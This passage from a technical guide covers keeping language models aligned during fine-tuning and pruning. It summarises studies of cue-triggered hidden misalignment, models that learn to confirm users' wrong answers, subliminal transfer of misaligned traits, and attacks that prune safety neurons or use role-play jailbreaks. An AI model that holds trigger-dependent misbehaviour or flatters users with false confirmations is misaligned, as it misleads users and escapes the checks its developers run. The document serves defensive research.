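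Mai and Kaczér tested a way to make safety examples cover the relevant context. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and added safety examples equal to 20% of the dataset. In one version, half of the safety examples were copies of the other half with a sentence from the bad dataset attached, such as a remark about a suspicious login. The copies kept the same safe answers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions that came with a sentence about the training subject.

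| Safety examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with an everyday sentence | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the bad dataset | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

On questions without a sentence about security, the general examples had already cut misalignment from 34–38% to 2–6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the remaining problem. Mai and Kaczér attribute the difference to a spurious correlation. In the original mixture, sentences about security appeared only with bad answers, so the model learned to misbehave whenever it saw one. The added copies removed that correlation.

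Everyday sentences gave much of the same benefit, which is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know which context is dangerous. But Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, and their test sentences covered the same subjects as the training data. The method covers only cues that appear in the training prompts, so it would miss a formatting instruction in a system prompt. The models also still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when asked directly about the training subject. Mai and Kaczér wanted to preserve that narrow behaviour, but a developer repairing a model would want to remove it, which requires good answers to the risky questions themselves.

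If the developer knows the exact trigger, training can target it directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that records the model's answers without the trigger, then trains the model to give the same answers when the trigger is present.

A small set of good examples may not prevent bad behavior on subjects far from the ones it covers. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a Gemma model to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The model also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. To stop it from confirming wrong answers to the original kind of arithmetic problem, they needed corrective examples of that kind. Examples from more distant subjects didn't help.

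Directed training isn't always worthwhile. If the developer can keep users out of the risky context, or has too few good examples to cover it, a partial repair may only make the problem harder to find. In either case, it is safer to avoid any regularizer that might amplify the model's existing disposition.

### Choosing what to pull toward, and on which prompts

For limiting unwanted changes during fine-tuning, a KL penalty has the advantage that the developer can choose which prompts it applies to. This matters most when there is no well-behaved older copy to use as the reference. The developer can then use the partially aligned model itself as the reference, applying the penalty only in contexts where that model behaves well and training on good examples in the risky context.

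Azarbal and colleagues tried a version of this on Qwen3-8B. They wanted the model to learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, and had about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data didn't improve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model learned less of the medical task. Applying a KL penalty to the good examples gave one of the best trade-offs between general alignment and learning the task among the seven methods, though it didn't remove the conflict between them.

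Kaczér and colleagues had more success with mixing. They chose safety examples on which misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned model, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of these cut broad misalignment by an average of 94%, while the models still learned the narrow task. Some of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cut-off of 30.

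Where the penalty is applied probably matters too. Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the new task's own examples, and it kept their model from learning the changed arithmetic symbols. A penalty on separate prompts leaves the model freer to learn the task.

Neither experiment tested whether misalignment returned when prompts resembled the training data, and *Conditional misalignment* and *ContextLift* didn't test KL penalties. The penalty's good results on ordinary questions therefore don't rule out a hidden disposition.

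### Pruning with the weak spot in view

Moderate quantization is a safer first choice than heavy pruning for making a model smaller, because it usually changes refusals less. When pruning is necessary, a developer can adapt the method to account for a known weakness.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, did this for social bias. They started from SparseGPT, a pruning method that deletes weights and then adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the original. They calibrated it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a claim about women drivers and the same claim about men. Their version minimises

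error = ½(‖d₀‖² + ‖d₁‖²) + ‖d₀ − d₁‖²

where d₀ and d₁ are the changes that pruning makes to the layer's output for the two sentences. If pruning moves both outputs by +1, the error is 1. If it moves one by +1 and the other by −1, the error is 5. The method therefore avoids deletions that change how differently the model treats the two groups.

The table gives the share of correct answers on UnQover, a test in which the right answer is always that the text doesn't say.

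| Model | Pruning | Unpruned | SparseGPT | Bias-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 weight in 4 | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 1 weight in 4 | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 weight in 4 | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 weights in 4 | 73.2% | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 in 4, broader calibration text | 73.2% | 42.5% | 47.3% |

With light pruning, the bias-aware version did better than SparseGPT on all three models. With heavier pruning, it did worse until Proskurina and colleagues added ordinary conversations to the calibration text. Even then Qwen lost more than a third of its original score, so the method can't make heavy pruning safe.

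Llama's jump to 60.5%, twice the original model's score, is harder to interpret. The formula preserves the original model's treatment of the two groups, including any bias, so it doesn't explain the increase. Proskurina and colleagues point out that the unpruned Llama was much less certain of its answers than Qwen, which would make them easier to change. On BBQ, a similar test, the same pruned Llama scored 70.7%, below the unpruned model's 76.4%. A developer who used only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about whether pruning had helped.

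Another option is to make safe behaviour less fragile before pruning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested this by gradually switching off safety neurons during training and switching them back on afterwards. They identified these neurons by comparing responses to closely matched harmful and harmless requests. The training used only 2,000 examples.

They then attacked the models by deleting the neurons that appeared most important to safety. On a scale from 0 (no useful harmful content) to 1, the training lowered the attack's score from 0.81 to 0.11 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.33 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The training also helped with harmful requests worded as role-play, where chat models are often weak. Llama-3-8B complied with 36% of these requests before the training and 16% after.

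These were deliberate attacks, and refusals might respond differently to ordinary pruning. All four models refused 4% or less of harmless requests, so excessive caution doesn't seem to explain the gain. That figure may be too low, however, because the training data included 150 prompts from the same test of excessive caution. With another defence that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared, the model refused 48% of the harmless requests.

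### Finding the right strength

The developer should try strengths from zero to a level that clearly hurts task performance, perhaps tripling the value each time. If nothing changes at any strength, the range was probably too low, as the usual weight decay values would be for an adapter.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of such a sweep. The paper is about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. A Qwen model instructed to be misaligned wrote sequences of numbers, and a fresh copy of Qwen was trained on them. The copy then gave misaligned answers to 29.6% of open-ended questions, up from none before training.

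Liu and colleagues compared a KL penalty at five strengths with corridor regularization, a directed method that restricts movement along one trait. It calculates a score, s, from how far the model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers have moved since training began. The weights in this score come from comparing the model's behaviour under biased and neutral instructions. The loss is

loss = training loss + λ · (distance of s outside the corridor)²

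The corridor is a narrow band around zero where no penalty applies. If the band runs from −0.1 to 0.1, a score of 0.05 has no penalty and a score of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.04λ. The penalty does not otherwise restrict how the model changes.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 0 |
| KL, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 |
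| KL, strength 1.5 | 13.6% | −6.5 |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 |
| KL, strength 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 0.0 |

A KL penalty of strength 2 lowered accuracy by 8.8 points and left more misalignment than the corridor, which did not lower accuracy. The difference in accuracy is clearer than the difference in misalignment, because each misalignment rate is an average of three training runs and the corridor's rate varied by about 5 points between runs.

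Accuracy here means how well the model reproduced the number sequences, so the losses under the KL penalty aren't evidence that the model became less capable in general. The corridor sometimes lowered accuracy too, by about 4 points for a Llama model in experiments on animal preferences.

The corridor held the average score at almost exactly zero, yet 6.5% of answers were still misaligned, so some misalignment must have developed in ways the score didn't measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could get worse with longer training, as it did when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised selected internal features.

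For a partially aligned model, the corridor's centre matters as much as its width. Liu and colleagues centred it on the model before fine-tuning, which was well behaved. The same corridor around a flawed model would help preserve the flaw. The corridor can therefore prevent a known trait from developing, but a developer would have to move its centre to repair an existing flaw.

### When to stop, and what to check afterwards

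A stopping rule for a partially aligned model should set a floor for every context. In the worked example, the developer could reject any checkpoint where honesty fell by more than two points in either context, then choose the remaining checkpoint with the best task performance. A developer pruning a finished model can use the same rule to find the highest acceptable sparsity.

Trying five strengths and saving ten checkpoints for each gives 50 candidates, and the best score among them will partly reflect luck. The final measurement therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. It should cover every context from the first measurement, with and without cues from the training data, as well as refusals of harmless requests.

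| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contexts improve and weak ones get worse | Amplification | Reject the setting and repair the weak contexts first |
| Weak contexts improve and strong ones get worse | Erosion, or a pull toward an unsuitable reference | Reduce the strength or change the reference |
| Refusals rise on harmful and harmless requests alike | General caution | Add harmless requests that look risky to the training data |
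| Behaviour is stable but the model hasn't learned the task | The penalty is too strong, or applies to the wrong prompts | Lower it, or apply it to separate prompts |
| Ordinary prompts look safe but cued prompts don't | A hidden disposition | Train on safe answers that include the cue |
| The chosen model does worse on the new prompts | A lucky selection | Choose again using more answers |

These patterns suggest explanations but do not prove them. Showing that the regularizer caused the change still requires an untouched copy and a control with random damage, as in the test for amplification.

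Results on individual questions can reveal problems that even the context averages miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, the average misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

### When a generic method is the better choice

Directed methods require the developer to know what to look for. The corridor requires a measurable trait, and bias-aware pruning requires pairs of sentences that expose the bias. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models often can't tell in advance what the models will learn from the customers' data. If the company has a trustworthy original model, a KL penalty for diverging from it can limit many kinds of unwanted change at once, including ones nobody has identified.

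A directed method can also do more damage than a generic one. Kaczér and colleagues tested preventive steering, which adds an internal activity pattern associated with evil during training so that training on bad data changes the weights less in that direction. With ordinary fine-tuning, it reduced broad misalignment by an average of 97%. But in their reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, where a moderate KL penalty had done little harm, the same steering setting lowered accuracy from 66% to 38%.

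A generic regularizer is also reasonable when the new task is close to what the model already does, since a KL penalty then interferes little with learning it. It is also reasonable when safety matters more than learning the task fully. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, the strongest KL penalty had the lowest average misalignment, at 3.6%.

If the model is already well on the right side of the neutral point in every context, amplification would be welcome, and the main risk is that a strong setting erodes good behaviour. The developer can then choose a regularizer for ordinary reasons, such as size or speed, and use the context-by-context test as a safeguard. If the model remains on the wrong side in some context, and the developer can't repair it and has no trustworthy reference model, it is safest to set any optional regularizer to zero.
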